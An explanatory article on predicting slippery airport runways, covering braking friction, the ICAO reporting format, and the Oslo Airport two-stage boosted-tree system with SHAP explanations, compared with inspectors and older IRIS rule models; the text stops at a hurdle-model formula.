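# Two-stage models for runway decisions: predicting whether a runway is slippery, how slippery it is, and how sure the prediction is

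## How the slipperiness of a runway is judged and reported

A two-stage system for runway decisions runs two statistical models in sequence on weather data and runway reports. One model predicts whether a runway is slippery, and the other estimates how slippery it is. Airport staff can use both results when they decide whether to treat or close a runway, and the resulting runway report helps pilots decide whether to land. The best-documented system predicts slippery runways at Oslo Airport in Norway. Such models supplement an older routine in which an inspector examines the runway, the airport sends out a coded report, and pilots use the code to work out how much runway they need.

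### Friction and braking action

A landing aircraft slows down through air drag, reverse thrust from the engines and the wheel brakes. Drag and reverse thrust work best at high speed. *Objective Assessment* (Johnsen, 2014) reports that drag matters little in practice well below 100 knots, and that crews commonly stow the thrust reversers between 80 and 60 knots. The last part of the stop therefore depends on the wheel brakes, which can slow the aircraft only as much as the tires' grip on the runway allows.

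The friction coefficient expresses that limit as the braking force the tires get from the runway divided by the weight resting on them. Boeing divides by the weight of the whole aircraft, while Airbus allows for the share that rests on wheels without brakes. If the wheel brakes alone slow the aircraft and every wheel has a brake, the stopping distance is *v*²/(2*μg*), where *v* is the speed, *μ* the friction coefficient and *g* the acceleration of gravity. From 60 knots, about 31 metres per second, an aircraft needs roughly 240 metres to stop at a coefficient of 0.20 and 970 metres at 0.05.

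Snow, ice and slush lower the friction coefficient because they separate the tire from the pavement. When two surfaces slide against each other, the weaker one gives way, so the strength of the snow or ice limits the friction. Deep water or slush can also lift the tire off the surface (hydroplaning). Slipperiness also depends heavily on temperature and moisture. At Svalbard Airport, in the Norwegian Arctic, liquid water made up on average less than 8% of the mass of new snow when the air was colder than −10 °C, and 17% between −2 °C and 0 °C. Even snow that looks dry can act as a lubricant on top of ice. The tires' grip also keeps the aircraft straight, so a crosswind makes a slippery runway more dangerous.

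Pilots describe grip in words, on a scale called braking action. Braking is "good" when the aircraft slows normally for the brake effort applied, "medium" when it slows noticeably less, and "poor" when it slows significantly less. The lowest rating, called "nil" in the US and "less than poor" in the international format, means the brakes do almost nothing and the pilot may be unable to steer. In a Norwegian trial, engineers matched good to an aircraft friction coefficient of at least 0.20, medium to 0.10–0.19, and poor to anything lower.

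### The reporting format

Airports in most of the world now report runway conditions in the Global Reporting Format of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards. The format grew out of American work, and US airports adopted their version on 1 October 2016. The European Union followed on 12 August 2021. According to the aviation news outlet AIN, ICAO's own date for the change was 4 November 2021.

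Inspectors assess each third of the runway separately and record the type of contamination, its depth and the share of the surface it covers. *EASA Regulations on GRF implementation* (Stefanioros, 2021) describes the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) procedure. Inspectors report coverage as 25, 50, 75 or 100%, rounding up. They report depth when snow or slush reaches 3 mm or standing water reaches 4 mm. If contamination covers more than 25% of any third of the runway, they look up the runway condition code for that surface in the runway condition assessment matrix.

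| Code | Surface (European version) | Braking action |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Dry | – |
| 5 | Frost; water, slush or snow up to 3 mm deep | Good |
| 4 | Compacted snow at −15 °C or colder; specially prepared winter runway | Good to medium |
| 3 | Compacted snow above −15 °C; more than 3 mm of snow; snow on compacted snow; wet pavement with known poor grip | Medium |
| 2 | More than 3 mm of standing water or slush | Medium to poor |
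| 1 | Ice | Poor |
| 0 | Wet ice; water on compacted snow; snow on ice | Less than poor |

Suppose compacted snow covers the first two thirds of a runway at −8 °C, and dry snow on ice covers half of the last third. The codes are 3/3/0 and the coverage is 100/100/50 percent. The inspector has to tell whether fresh snow lies on compacted snow, which gives a 3, or on ice, which gives a 0.

The matrix gives only an initial code. Inspectors may lower any code if other evidence, such as vehicle braking, weather or pilot reports, suggests the surface is more slippery. Under the European rules, they cannot raise codes 2 to 5. They can raise a 1 or 0 to 3 at most, and only if assessments support the change and the airport keeps checking that the surface has not deteriorated. The "specially prepared winter runway" in the table is a European addition for airports where compacted snow or ice lies for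 long periods. To use it, an airport needs approval from its national authority and must compare its reports with braking data from aircraft.

The latest revisions left the codes unchanged, but one change is pending in Europe. ICAO's Amendment 18 to its airport standards has applied since 27 November 2025. The summary in EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2026-01 (A)* (2026) lists new rules for lights, signs and aprons, and none for condition codes. Under EASA's current rules, a third of a runway with up to 25% coverage gets a 6, the code for a dry surface. EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2026-01 (C)* (2026) would reserve the 6 for coverage below 10% and assign a 5 from 10 to 25%. EASA considers the change important enough for safety to act before ICAO does, and it took comments until 23 June 2026. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the procedure in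 an advisory circular. SKYbrary's *Surface Friction Measurement and Prediction in Winter Operations* (2025) still listed the October 2020 version in September 2025.

### Who decides what

The runway inspector assesses the runway, and the airport operator is responsible for the assessment. The operator also decides whether to sweep, sand or apply chemicals, and whether to close the runway. In the United States, however, the operator must close the runway if braking is nil, the lowest rating on the scale (Werfelman, 2016, *Winterized*).

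Aeronautical information services publish the finished report as a notice, called a SNOWTAM internationally and a FICON NOTAM in the United States. Air traffic controllers, who do not judge the runway's condition themselves, relay the report by radio or in a recorded broadcast. The notice identifies the runway by its lower number and lists the codes from that end, but controllers give them in the direction of landing. If the notice lists 3/3/0, a pilot landing from the other end would hear 0, 3, 3.

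An airline dispatcher uses the report to plan the flight, including the fuel and an alternative airport. The pilots combine the codes with the manufacturer's performance data to calculate the landing distance, and the captain decides whether to land. A pilot who finds the braking worse than reported must tell the controllers, who must inform the airport operator without delay. A European airport must reassess a runway that it has coded 2 or better after two "poor" reports in a row. A single "less than poor" report leads to a reassessment and possibly to a halt in operations.

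### Why the usual evidence is weak

For decades airports tried to replace the inspector's judgment with measurement. They drove vehicles or towed trailers down the runway, braked a test wheel and reported the friction. The most thorough criticism of this practice is Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Winter Operations, Friction Measurements and Conditions for Friction Predictions* (2011), which studies 30 accidents and incidents on slippery surfaces at Norwegian airports between 1999 and 2010. Of the 30, nine were accidents or serious incidents and four took place at Oslo Airport.

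In all 30 cases, the investigators estimated that the aircraft obtained a friction coefficient of about 0.05, which is poor. The reported values were mostly far higher. Airports had measured 0.50–0.60 or estimated the braking action as good in two cases, 0.40–0.50 or good in ten, 0.30–0.40 or medium to good in 13, and 0.22–0.29 or poor to medium in three. The other two cases had no measurement or estimate.

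Some of that gap is expected, since an aircraft gets less friction than a test wheel, and engineers have formulas for the conversion. For a vehicle reading *m*, Norwegian trials from around 1950 put aircraft friction at 0.5*m*, NASA's tests put it at 0.2*m* + (5/7)*m*², and a later Canadian programme put it at 0.02 + 0.4*m*. A reading of 0.30 therefore converts to 0.15, 0.12 or 0.14, all of which count as medium. The problem is the error in a single reading, which the investigators put at about ±0.10 on dry contamination and up to ±0.20 on wet. They found that halving the reading worked on dry compacted snow or ice, but that no conversion worked consistently on other surfaces. NASA had been more positive in 1990, when its researchers predicted aircraft friction on snow and ice from vehicle readings to within ±0.1. But an error of 0.1 is enough to turn poor into medium, so the two findings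 differ less than they seem to.

The Norwegian investigators' counts cover only landings that had gone wrong, so they cannot show how often readings are misleading across all landings. They do show that a landing can go wrong despite a high reading, and regulators have largely accepted this. European airports no longer report friction measurements to pilots, and the FAA also rejects the practice in its circular. Airside International's *ICAO tackles runway excursion issues* explains that ICAO accepts measurements as one input only on compacted snow or ice, because loose snow and slush drag on the test wheel. Aircraft also cannot use the runway while the test vehicle is on it.

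Pilot reports describe how an actual aircraft braked, but they are subjective. Johnsen, whose company developed an on-board system for measuring braking, points out that drag and reverse thrust can make any landing "feel good" early on, and that pilots attribute this to the brakes. After several overruns, crews said the braking was good at first and then faded. A pilot who brakes gently also learns little about how much friction is available. That can be determined only from a friction-limited landing, in which the pilot demands more braking than the runway's friction can provide. The 2005 overrun at Chicago Midway, where an airliner ran off the runway onto a road in snow, led American investigators to ask for objective measurements from aircraft.

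Reports also go out of date, because snowfall, temperature and traffic can change a runway within minutes. On 1 February 2008 a KLM Boeing 737 landed at Oslo Airport in snow at 1 °C. The last runway report was almost two hours old and gave the braking action as medium. A crew that had landed two minutes earlier called it medium to poor. The KLM crew found the braking poor, could not slow down enough for the last exit, and stopped two metres beyond the lights at the end of the runway.

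The current format would have prevented some of the Norwegian errors. At Evenes in April 2010, the airport reported "medium to good" for two thirds of an ice-covered runway while snow was falling, and an aircraft skidded to within two metres of the edge. Today's matrix assigns ice a code of 1 and snow on ice a code of 0. But the code can be wrong even when the description of the runway is accurate. An FAA working group (2019) concluded that braking varies widely for the same type and depth of contamination and sometimes falls below the level the matrix implies. On wet runways, it may be as little as half what the standard models predict. The group suggested adding humidity, temperature and dew point, and training a machine learning model on braking data from aircraft.

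Norway's earlier IRIS project tested three ways of judging a runway's slipperiness against the braking that aircraft then achieved. According to Aviation Week's *Winter Operations Lessons From Norway*, a model based largely on weather came close to the actual performance in 86% of landings, runway inspectors in 77% and friction devices in 61%. These figures depend on what counts as close, and they do not distinguish harmless false alarms from missed slippery runways.

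### The vocabulary of the models

In an invented example, an airport has records of 1,000 winter landings and calls a landing slippery if the aircraft's friction coefficient was below 0.10. Fifty landings were slippery and 950 were not.

Before each landing, a classification model uses the weather and the runway report to estimate the probability that the runway is slippery, say 35%. The airport picks a warning threshold, here 30%, and the system warns whenever the probability is higher. Suppose 50 of 1,000 landings are slippery and the system warns before 40 of them. Its sensitivity, the share of slippery landings that it warns of, is 80%. If it gives no warning before 855 of the other 950 landings, its specificity, the share of non-slippery landings without a warning, is 90%, and the remaining 95 landings get false warnings. If the airport keeps the same model but lowers the threshold to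 10%, the system might warn before 47 slippery landings instead of 40, but the false warnings might double to 190.

A regression model estimates how slippery a runway is, here as a friction coefficient. Its error is the distance between the predicted and actual values. If the model predicts 0.08 and the actual value for the aircraft is 0.12, the error is 0.04.

Simple rules can also be judged by their sensitivity and specificity. The Norwegian investigators proposed that an air temperature within three degrees of the dew point, the temperature at which moisture begins to condense, is a sign of a slippery runway. This condition was present in 21 of their 30 cases, so a warning based on it alone would have had a sensitivity of 70% in that sample. The warning's specificity is unknown because the investigators did not count the ordinary landings made in equally damp air.

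## The Oslo system: one model for whether, one for how much

Counting false alarms requires records of ordinary landings, which Avinor, Norway's largest airport operator, has gathered for years. In *A Decision Support System for Safer Airplane Landings*, Midtfjord, De Bin and Huseby (2021) used 200,508 landings at Oslo Airport to train a classification model and a regression model.

### Working out how slippery past landings were

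Training either model requires knowing how slippery the runway was at each past landing. Nobody measures this directly, so Midtfjord and colleagues calculated it from flight recordings. Scandinavian Airlines and Norwegian Air Shuttle supplied the recordings from their Boeing 737s for the ten winters from 2009/10 to 2018/19. They cover the first 60 seconds after touchdown and include acceleration, brake pressure, flap position and engine thrust.

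The calculation starts from the equation of motion:

*m* · d*v*/d*t* = *T* − *D* − *mg* sin *ε* − *B*

Here *m* is the mass of the aircraft, d*v*/d*t* its acceleration (negative while it slows down), *T* the engine thrust (negative in reverse), *D* the air drag, *ε* the slope of the runway and *B* the force from the wheel brakes. A Boeing performance model supplies the thrust and drag. At Oslo the slope makes so little difference that the researchers set it to zero, which leaves *B* as the only unknown. The friction coefficient is then *B*/(*mg* − *L*), where *L* is the lift the wings still produce, which takes some of the weight off the wheels.

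Suppose a 60-tonne aircraft slows by 2 metres per second every second. The total braking force is 120 kilonewtons. If drag and reverse thrust provide 30 each, the wheel brakes provide the other 60. The aircraft weighs 589 kilonewtons, and if lift carries 59 of them, the coefficient is 60/530, or 0.11. If the model overestimates the reverse thrust by 10 kilonewtons, the true coefficient is 0.13.

The result is the friction the aircraft used, which equals the available friction only in a friction-limited landing. To find those landings, the researchers compared the brake pressure the pilot requested with the pressure implied by the measured deceleration. If the pilot requested more, the anti-skid system was holding the brakes back because the runway could not provide more grip. If this lasted at least three seconds, the researchers counted the landing as friction-limited.

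A landing counted as slippery if it was friction-limited and the coefficient was 0.15 or lower, which is the upper end of "medium" braking action on the scale used.

| Braking action | Friction coefficient |
|---|---|
| Nil | Up to 0.05 |
| Poor | 0.05–0.075 |
| Poor to medium | 0.075–0.10 |
| Medium | 0.10–0.15 |
| Medium to good | 0.15–0.20 |
| Good | Above 0.20 |

Slippery landings by this definition made up 2.57% of the total.

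| Type of landing | Landings | Share | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not friction-limited | 193,056 | 96.3% | Non-slippery |
| Friction-limited, coefficient above 0.15 | 2,289 | 1.1% | Non-slippery |
| Friction-limited, coefficient 0.15 or lower | 5,163 | 2.6% | Slippery |

The largest group of landings is also the least certain, because a pilot who brakes gently on a long runway can land on ice without reaching the limit of the friction. Midtfjord and colleagues accept that several of these landings probably took place in slippery conditions. They argue that the runway cannot have been dangerously slippery, since the aircraft did not need all the available friction. That is true of the aircraft that landed, but the next one may be heavier or faster, or have a tailwind. Some of the system's warnings that were counted as false may therefore have been right about the runway, and there is no way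 to tell from the data how many.

Besides the surface, the classes depend on tire pressure, tire wear and how hard the pilot brakes, which varies between pilots even in the same conditions. Sensor errors also affect the classes, and there were too many landings for the researchers to check each one.

### What goes into the models

Both models use the same 151 inputs. The runway reports supply the type, depth and coverage of the contamination and show whether staff have applied sand or chemicals. A report can describe up to three layers, such as dry snow on ice on frozen ruts. The researchers turned each of the 30 combinations in the data into a separate yes-or-no input.

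Staff must issue a new report at least every 24 hours, or when conditions change significantly, while the airport's weather sensors take readings every minute. The models use current readings of temperature, humidity, precipitation, visibility, air pressure, dew point and wind, and for most of these, readings from 1, 3, 6, 12 and 24 hours earlier. They also use the change in runway temperature, humidity and air pressure over those periods, and the total amount of rain, sleet, wet snow and dry snow.

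Weather history matters because the runway surface can differ greatly under the same current weather. A runway at −1 °C may be icy if it was wet and at 2 °C three hours ago, but probably isn't if it has been cold and dry all day. The models also have an input for which of Oslo's two runways the aircraft used. The researchers left out traffic, although they think it could improve the predictions.

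### Boosted trees

The researchers built both models with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the snow is more than 3 mm deep. Each path through the questions ends in a leaf, which holds a number. A single small tree predicts poorly, so boosting adds trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the remaining errors. The Oslo models contain between 50 and 250 trees.

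If *f*ₖ₋₁ is the model so far and *t*ₖ is the new tree, the updated model is

*f*ₖ(*x*) = *f*ₖ₋₁(*x*) + *ν* · *t*ₖ(*x*)

where *x* stands for the inputs and *ν* is a small number, here between about 0.1 and 0.2. It keeps each step short so that no single tree dominates.

A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is. For the classification model, the sum of the trees is a score *f*, which the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)) turns into a probability. The loss is −log *p* if the landing was slippery and −log(1 − *p*) if it was not. Confident mistakes therefore produce large losses: before a slippery landing, a predicted probability of 60% gives a loss of 0.5, while 1% gives 4.6. The regression model uses the squared difference between the predicted and actual friction coefficients, so an error of 0.04 gives four times the loss of an error of 0.02.

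XGBoost adds a penalty for complicated trees, *γN* + ½*λ*Σ*w*², where *N* is the number of leaves, *w* is the value in each leaf, and *γ* and *λ* set the strength of the penalty. It then approximates the loss using its slope and curvature at the current prediction. If the slopes for all landings in a leaf add up to *G* and the curvatures to *H*, the best value for the leaf is −*G*/(*H* + *λ*).

In the classification model, the slope for one landing is *p* − *y*, where *y* is 1 for a slippery landing and 0 otherwise, and the curvature is *p*(1 − *p*). Suppose a leaf contains 100 landings, 10 of them slippery, and the model so far gives each a probability of 2.57%. Then *G* is 2.57 − 10 = −7.43 and *H* is 2.50. With *λ* = 1, the leaf's value is 2.12. With *ν* = 0.1, the score of those landings rises by 0.21 and their probability rises from 2.6% to 3.2%. Later trees can bring the probability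 closer to the observed 10%.

Boosted trees suit this kind of data because they can combine temperatures with yes-or-no inputs and do not require friction to rise or fall steadily with temperature. Each question in a tree also has a default answer for missing values, so the system still produces a prediction if a sensor fails.

### Two models trained on different landings

The classification model was trained on all 200,508 landings, but the regression model was trained only on the 7,452 friction-limited ones, because the available friction is unknown for the rest.

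The regression model therefore estimates the friction coefficient on the assumption that the landing will be friction-limited. Of the landings in its training data, 69% were slippery. The model still produces an estimate on a dry, mild afternoon, but the estimate means little because the model has learned almost nothing from such afternoons. The classification model has to indicate whether the estimate is relevant.

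Neither model uses the other's output, and the two can disagree. The 2,289 friction-limited landings with good grip count as non-slippery for the classification model but are part of the regression model's training data. The system can therefore warn of a slippery runway while estimating a coefficient of 0.17, which is above the limit for "slippery". *Data-Driven Approach for Runway Braking Condition Assessment with Forecasting Capability* (Travnik and Hansman, 2023) calls the Oslo system a "two-stage approach" and describes its first stage as predicting whether a landing will be friction-limited. The actual first stage also requires a coefficient of 0.15 or less. Without that condition, the landings it counts as slippery would be exactly the kind used to train the regression model.

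### Explaining a prediction with SHAP values

Nobody can follow a prediction through 250 trees by hand, so the researchers added SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the inputs. The method comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players.

The starting point is the model's average prediction. The contribution of an input is the change in the prediction when its value becomes known. That change depends on which other inputs are already known, so the method averages over every possible order:

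*φ*ⱼ = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] · [*f*(*S* with *j*) − *f*(*S*)]

*M* is the number of inputs, *S* is any set of inputs without input *j*, |*S*| is the size of that set, and *f*(*S*) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in *S* are known.

Suppose an invented model has two inputs and an average prediction of 0.13. If only the snow depth is known, the prediction falls to 0.10. If only the temperature is known, it falls to 0.12, and if both are known, it falls to 0.08. Snow depth lowers the prediction by 0.03 if it comes first and by 0.04 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, −0.035. The value for temperature, calculated the same way, is −0.015. Together they account for the whole drop from 0.13 to 0.08.

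With 151 inputs, there are far too many possible sets to work through, but a faster algorithm for trees computes the values almost instantly. The regression model's values are in units of the friction coefficient, and the classification model's are in units of the score *f* before it is converted to a probability.

For example, the regression model predicted a coefficient of 0.12, which is medium braking action, for Oslo's west runway at 22:23 on 8 February 2018. The main reason was 8 mm of dry snow on ice. An air temperature close to zero and low visibility also lowered the estimate. A dew point well below the air temperature raised it, because moisture was unlikely to condense and freeze on the surface. The location also raised it, because the west runway generally gets higher predictions than the east one.

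The researchers also combined the SHAP values from many landings to see which inputs matter most. In the classification model, the depth of contamination mattered most, and a colder runway, humid air and heavy precipitation also raised the predicted probability of slippery conditions. In the regression model, the most important input was the amount of dry snow over the previous 24 hours, followed by the depth of contamination.

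These SHAP values describe the model and are easily mistaken for facts about the runway. A wet surface lowers the predicted probability of a slippery landing, most likely because a report of "wet" means there is no snow or ice. Sand raises the probability, perhaps only because staff put sand on slippery runways. When several inputs contain similar information, XGBoost tends to use one and ignore the others, so an input with a SHAP value near zero may still have a large physical effect. SHAP values also add up to the prediction whether it is right or wrong, so they do not show how reliable it is.

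Wind cannot change the friction between tire and runway, but it affects how hard a pilot has to brake and steer, and so whether a landing becomes friction-limited. The SHAP values show that the classification model reflects this effect, and Midtfjord and colleagues conclude that the model predicts landing conditions more than the state of the surface. In the regression model, stronger wind in one direction along the runway goes with a higher friction coefficient, which they attribute to the formulas used to calculate the coefficients. If they are right, the regression model has learned some artifacts of those formulas as well as the physics.

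### The rule-based models in IRIS

Norwegian airports were already using two older models, which run in Avinor's Integrated Runway Information System (IRIS). Avinor started the work around 2000, hoping to report on runways without closing them for friction measurements. The first plan was to calculate friction directly from a few weather measurements. In Eurasia Review's *Landing On Icy Runways Made Safer With Mathematics And Big Data*, Arne Huseby, who co-wrote the Oslo study, calls this "charming" but naive, because friction does not rise or fall in a straight line with temperature and other conditions.

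The project then turned to expert knowledge. Marit Rabbe, a meteorologist at Avinor, helped the group to describe types of weather that make runways slippery, and Huseby translated them into mathematical rules. The resulting scenario model has eight scenarios. The one for snow applies if all of these conditions held over the previous four hours:

- snow, sleet or drifting snow occurred at least once
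- the air temperature stayed between −8 °C and 2 °C
- the runway temperature stayed at or below 0 °C
- the relative humidity stayed at 85% or higher

Two other scenarios involve fog, which can freeze on the runway as black ice. The scenario model uses only weather data and gives a warning or no warning, with no estimate of how slippery the runway is.

The runway model does estimate this. It first gives the contamination in the runway report a base score from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). *The IRIS runway model* (Klein-Paste, 2016) lists six further terms that can each raise or lower the score by up to 2: coverage, depth, runway temperature, humidity, chemicals and sand. The model keeps the total between 1 and 5. For instance, if the contamination scored 3, a runway temperature close to the melting point took off 1 and sand added 1, the result would be 3, or medium.

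The adjustments reflect how the materials behave. According to Aviation Week, the model lowers the score for ice, compacted snow or frozen ruts when the runway is warmer than −2 °C, because they may be about to melt. Ice and compacted snow also tend to be more slippery in humid air, even well below freezing. Chemicals can keep a wet runway from freezing, but on dry compacted snow or ice they start to melt the surface, which often reduces grip.

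Klein-Paste also compared the runway model with the American matrix for condition codes, using 6,418 friction-limited landings. The runway model came within one category of the actual braking in 82% of them. Codes taken straight from the matrix did so in 34%, and upgraded codes in 79%. Since upgrading the codes helped so much, the initial codes must often have been too cautious.

IRIS repeats its calculations every minute in winter and alerts ground crews when landing conditions become difficult. It does not alert pilots, partly because strict international rules govern what airports may tell them. Inspectors can adjust their own grade after comparing it with the runway model's, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *Safe landings on slippery runways*. By the time of the Oslo study, 16 Norwegian airports used IRIS.

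### How well each method found slippery landings

Midtfjord and colleagues compared their classification model with both older models and with the inspectors' reports. They tested it on landings held back from training. Their model gave a warning whenever the probability was above 2.57%, the share of slippery landings in the data. The researchers counted a grade of medium or worse from the inspectors or the runway model as a warning.

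| Method | Slippery landings with a warning | Slippery landings missed | False warnings | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification model | 4,740 | 423 | 28,863 | 0.918 | 0.852 |
| Inspectors | 4,006 | 1,157 | 20,679 | 0.776 | 0.894 |
| Scenario model | 4,223 | 940 | 78,894 | 0.818 | 0.596 |
| Runway model | 3,905 | 1,258 | 46,967 | 0.756 | 0.760 |

The classification model missed about a third as many slippery landings as the inspectors did, but gave about 8,000 more false warnings. Raising the model's warning threshold until its sensitivity matches the inspectors' 0.78 makes the comparison fairer. The model's specificity is then 0.94, compared with 0.89 for the inspectors. At that threshold, it catches the same number of slippery landings with roughly 12,000 false warnings over the ten winters, instead of the inspectors' 20,679.

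The area under the curve measures performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen slippery landing than to a randomly chosen non-slippery one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The classification model scored 0.948, with little variation across the ten parts of the data on which the researchers tested it. Even with this high score, only about one warning in seven was correct at the 2.57% threshold, because slippery landings are so rare.

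The comparison is somewhat unfair to the inspectors. They grade the surface on a scale and are not asked to predict whether the next landing will be friction-limited with a coefficient of 0.15 or less, so an inspector who reports "medium" may not mean it as a warning. Their report may also be hours old by the time an aircraft lands, while the model uses weather readings from the same minute. The model also uses wind, which affects how hard pilots brake but isn't part of a description of the surface. The result is good evidence that the model predicts slippery landings better than the last published report does, but weaker evidence that it judges a surface better than an inspector who is looking at it.

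### How well each method estimated the friction

The regression model's predictions were off by 0.0254 on average. That is a full step of braking action at the slippery end of the scale, where "poor" and "poor to medium" are each 0.025 wide, and half a step in the "medium" range. Some of the error probably comes from the calculated coefficients themselves, because a 10-kilonewton mistake in the reverse thrust can shift a coefficient by about 0.02.

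The inspectors and the runway model give only a braking action grade, so the researchers converted the predicted and actual coefficients to grades for the comparison.

| Method | Average error in steps | Within one step |
|---|---|---|
| Regression model | 0.54 | 93% |
| Inspectors | 0.71 | 87% |
| Runway model | 0.84 | 82% |

Being within one step is a lenient standard, since always answering "medium" would meet it for every coefficient between 0.075 and 0.20. The average error separates the methods more clearly, and the regression model did best on that too. All these figures cover only friction-limited landings, whereas inspectors and the runway model have to grade the runway for every landing.

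The inspectors' 87% is up from 77% in the earlier IRIS trial, which applied the same standard to 1,261 friction-limited landings from 2008/09 to 2010/11. Midtfjord and colleagues credit the airports' efforts to improve their reports, but IRIS may also have helped. Klein-Paste notes that inspectors did not see the runway model's results during the earlier trial. Once the system was in use, they could check their grades against it.

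### The models without runway reports

The researchers also trained both models on weather data alone, and the results hardly changed. Sensitivity went from 0.918 to 0.916 and specificity from 0.852 to 0.850, while the average error in the friction coefficient rose from 0.0254 to 0.0257. The models made up for the missing reports by relying more on runway temperature and on how much snow and rain had fallen, which indicate what was probably on the runway. These results suggest that the Oslo system could run on a weather forecast, although Travnik and Hansman group it with methods that need up-to-date information on contamination and so cannot look far ahead.

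These results do not show that airports could do without inspectors, because every landing in the data took place on a runway that staff had inspected, treated if necessary and kept open. The models learned how weather relates to friction under that routine, and the relationship could change if the routine did. The data also exclude times when the runway was closed, which probably included some of the worst conditions.

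### Later work

The published models have been trained and tested only at Oslo. Avinor's full data set covers 13 airports, but Midtfjord and colleagues recommend a separate model for each because the airports differ in weather, maintenance, runway length and traffic. When they wrote the paper, they were testing the method at other airports and planned to extend it to forecasts some hours ahead.

In their next paper on the subject, *A copula-based boosting model for time-to-event prediction with dependent censoring*, Midtfjord, De Bin and Huseby (2022) included the landings that the regression model leaves out. They trained a single regression on all types of landing and treated the friction used in ordinary landings as a lower limit. Midtfjord's doctoral thesis, *Machine learning methods for safety-critical systems with time dependency*, brings the runway papers together and adds a time-series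 model that estimates its own uncertainty.

Avinor has since concentrated on the use of chemicals. The research institute SINTEF describes a project, *smart use of chemicals on runways*, to predict how long chemicals stay on a runway and how the runway's temperature will change. The plan was to test the result inside Avinor's existing decision-support system. The consultancy BCG, which worked with Avinor on the programme, reports that Avinor also built a trial AI model in three months. The model predicts runway conditions up to six hours ahead, with and without chemicals, and shows the reasons for its predictions. BCG gives no accuracy figures. Neither account mentions the boosted-tree models from Oslo, so it is unclear whether Avinor has put them into service.

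## Other ways to combine the two questions

The Oslo system gives two separate predictions and leaves the user to combine them. Other designs use one model's output to determine whether the other runs, multiply the two results into one probability, or replace both models with a chain of classifiers or a single regression. The designs differ mostly in what happens when a model is wrong.

### Hard gates

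With a hard gate, the system runs the regression model only after the classification model has given a warning. This avoids using the regression model on dry, mild days, when its estimates mean little. But when the classification model misses a slippery runway, the user gets no friction estimate. At Oslo, a hard gate would have left users without an estimate for all 423 slippery landings that the classification model missed, even if the regression model would have predicted a coefficient as low as 0.06.

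A gate also turns a small change in probability into a large change in what the screen shows. If the probability rises from 2.5% to 2.6%, the screen goes from blank to "poor", although conditions have hardly changed.

American maps of in-flight icing, the ice that builds up on aircraft in cold clouds, show how this can mislead. The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) developed the maps, which show how severe the icing is likely to be. According to NCAR's *Current Icing Product (CIP)*, users can grey out the severity wherever the probability of icing is below 25% or 50%. The aviation magazine Twin & Turbine compared forecasts for up to 12 hours ahead with the 50% mask on. Forecasts become less certain further ahead, so the probabilities fell and the icing over the Dakotas seemed to shrink. At 12 hours, no area on the map passed 50%. A pilot might conclude that flying later was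 safer, when the icing could be worse. A forecast of slippery runways would have the same problem with any warning threshold well above the base rate.

The screen that Midtfjord and colleagues propose for Oslo always shows both predictions but explains only one. It lists the reasons for the friction estimate if the classification model gives a warning, and the reasons for the classification if it doesn't. The researchers wanted to explain the model whose training best covers the conditions. If the classification model misses a slippery runway, the screen still shows any low friction estimate, but not the reasons for it.

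### Two outputs side by side

Without the mask, the icing maps have long shown two outputs side by side. One map gives the probability of icing, on a scale that stops at 85% because the data are never good enough to be certain. Another gives the severity as none, trace, light, moderate or heavy. Vietor Weather's *Icing Help* defines these categories by how long a quarter of an inch of ice takes to build up: 15 minutes to an hour for light icing, 5 to 15 minutes for moderate, and less than 5 minutes for the top category.

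The first maps showed only how likely icing was. Politovich, McDonough and Bernstein explain in *The CIP Inflight Icing Severity Algorithm* that this limited the maps' use, because many aircraft are not allowed to fly in icing of certain severities. Separate maps of probability and severity also serve pilots with different needs, which a single combined number could not do. Vietor Weather advises pilots of aircraft without icing certification to be especially cautious wherever the map shows any severity, whatever the probability. The pilot of a certified aircraft might worry only about moderate icing with a high probability.

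The disadvantage is that users have to combine the maps themselves and can easily get it wrong. *Introducing the Current Icing Product (CIP) and Forecast Icing Product (FIP) Freezing* (Rugg, Haggerty and colleagues, 2024) defines the probability as the chance of any supercooled water (water that is still liquid below 0 °C). If the maps give 50% and "moderate" for the same place, the chance of some icing is 50%, but the chance of moderate icing could be lower. Even Politovich, one of the developers, blurred this distinction. In an interview for *wx watch internet icing upgrades*, published by AOPA, an American pilots' association, Politovich described the new product as giving "the probability of a certain intensity of icing".

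Two outputs on separate maps are not necessarily independent. In the 2004 version of the severity algorithm, the calculation starts from the first output. If the icing potential, an early form of the probability, is above 0.05, the algorithm assumes light icing and sets a starting value of 0.375 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the potential for large supercooled drops is above 0.05, it assumes moderate icing and starts from 0.625. It then adjusts the starting value *c* with three other pieces of evidence. In rising air, the formula is

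severity = *c* + ⅓[(1 − *c*)*w* + (*r* − *c*) + (1 − *c*)*u*]

where *w* is a score for liquid water in the weather model, *r* is the severity in nearby pilot reports and *u* is a score for the rising air. Suppose the algorithm starts from light icing, the water score is 0.5, a nearby pilot has reported moderate icing (0.625) and the score for rising air is 0.4. The severity is then 0.375 + ⅓(0.3125 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.65, or roughly moderate.

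The algorithm does not lower the severity if the weather model predicts no liquid water. Politovich and colleagues chose this rule because at least 40% of pilots' icing reports came from places where the model had predicted none. As a result, a false icing potential of 0.06 can put "light" on the severity map with no other evidence of icing, so agreement between the icing potential and severity maps is weaker confirmation than it looks.

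The National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Domestic Aviation Forecast System (DAFS) v1.0* (2026) announced a new icing forecast starting 30 March 2026, with a 3 km grid and hourly forecasts up to 18 hours ahead. This latest version still issues probability, severity and large supercooled drops as three separate outputs.

### Multiplying the two parts

A hurdle model combines the two questions in one formula. Its name comes from the idea that a case must clear a hurdle before it has a size to measure. Here, the hurdle is that the landing becomes friction-limited. If *F* is the available friction and *c* is any limit of interest, then

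P(*F* ≤ *c*) = P(friction-limited) × P(*F* ≤ *c*, given friction-limited)

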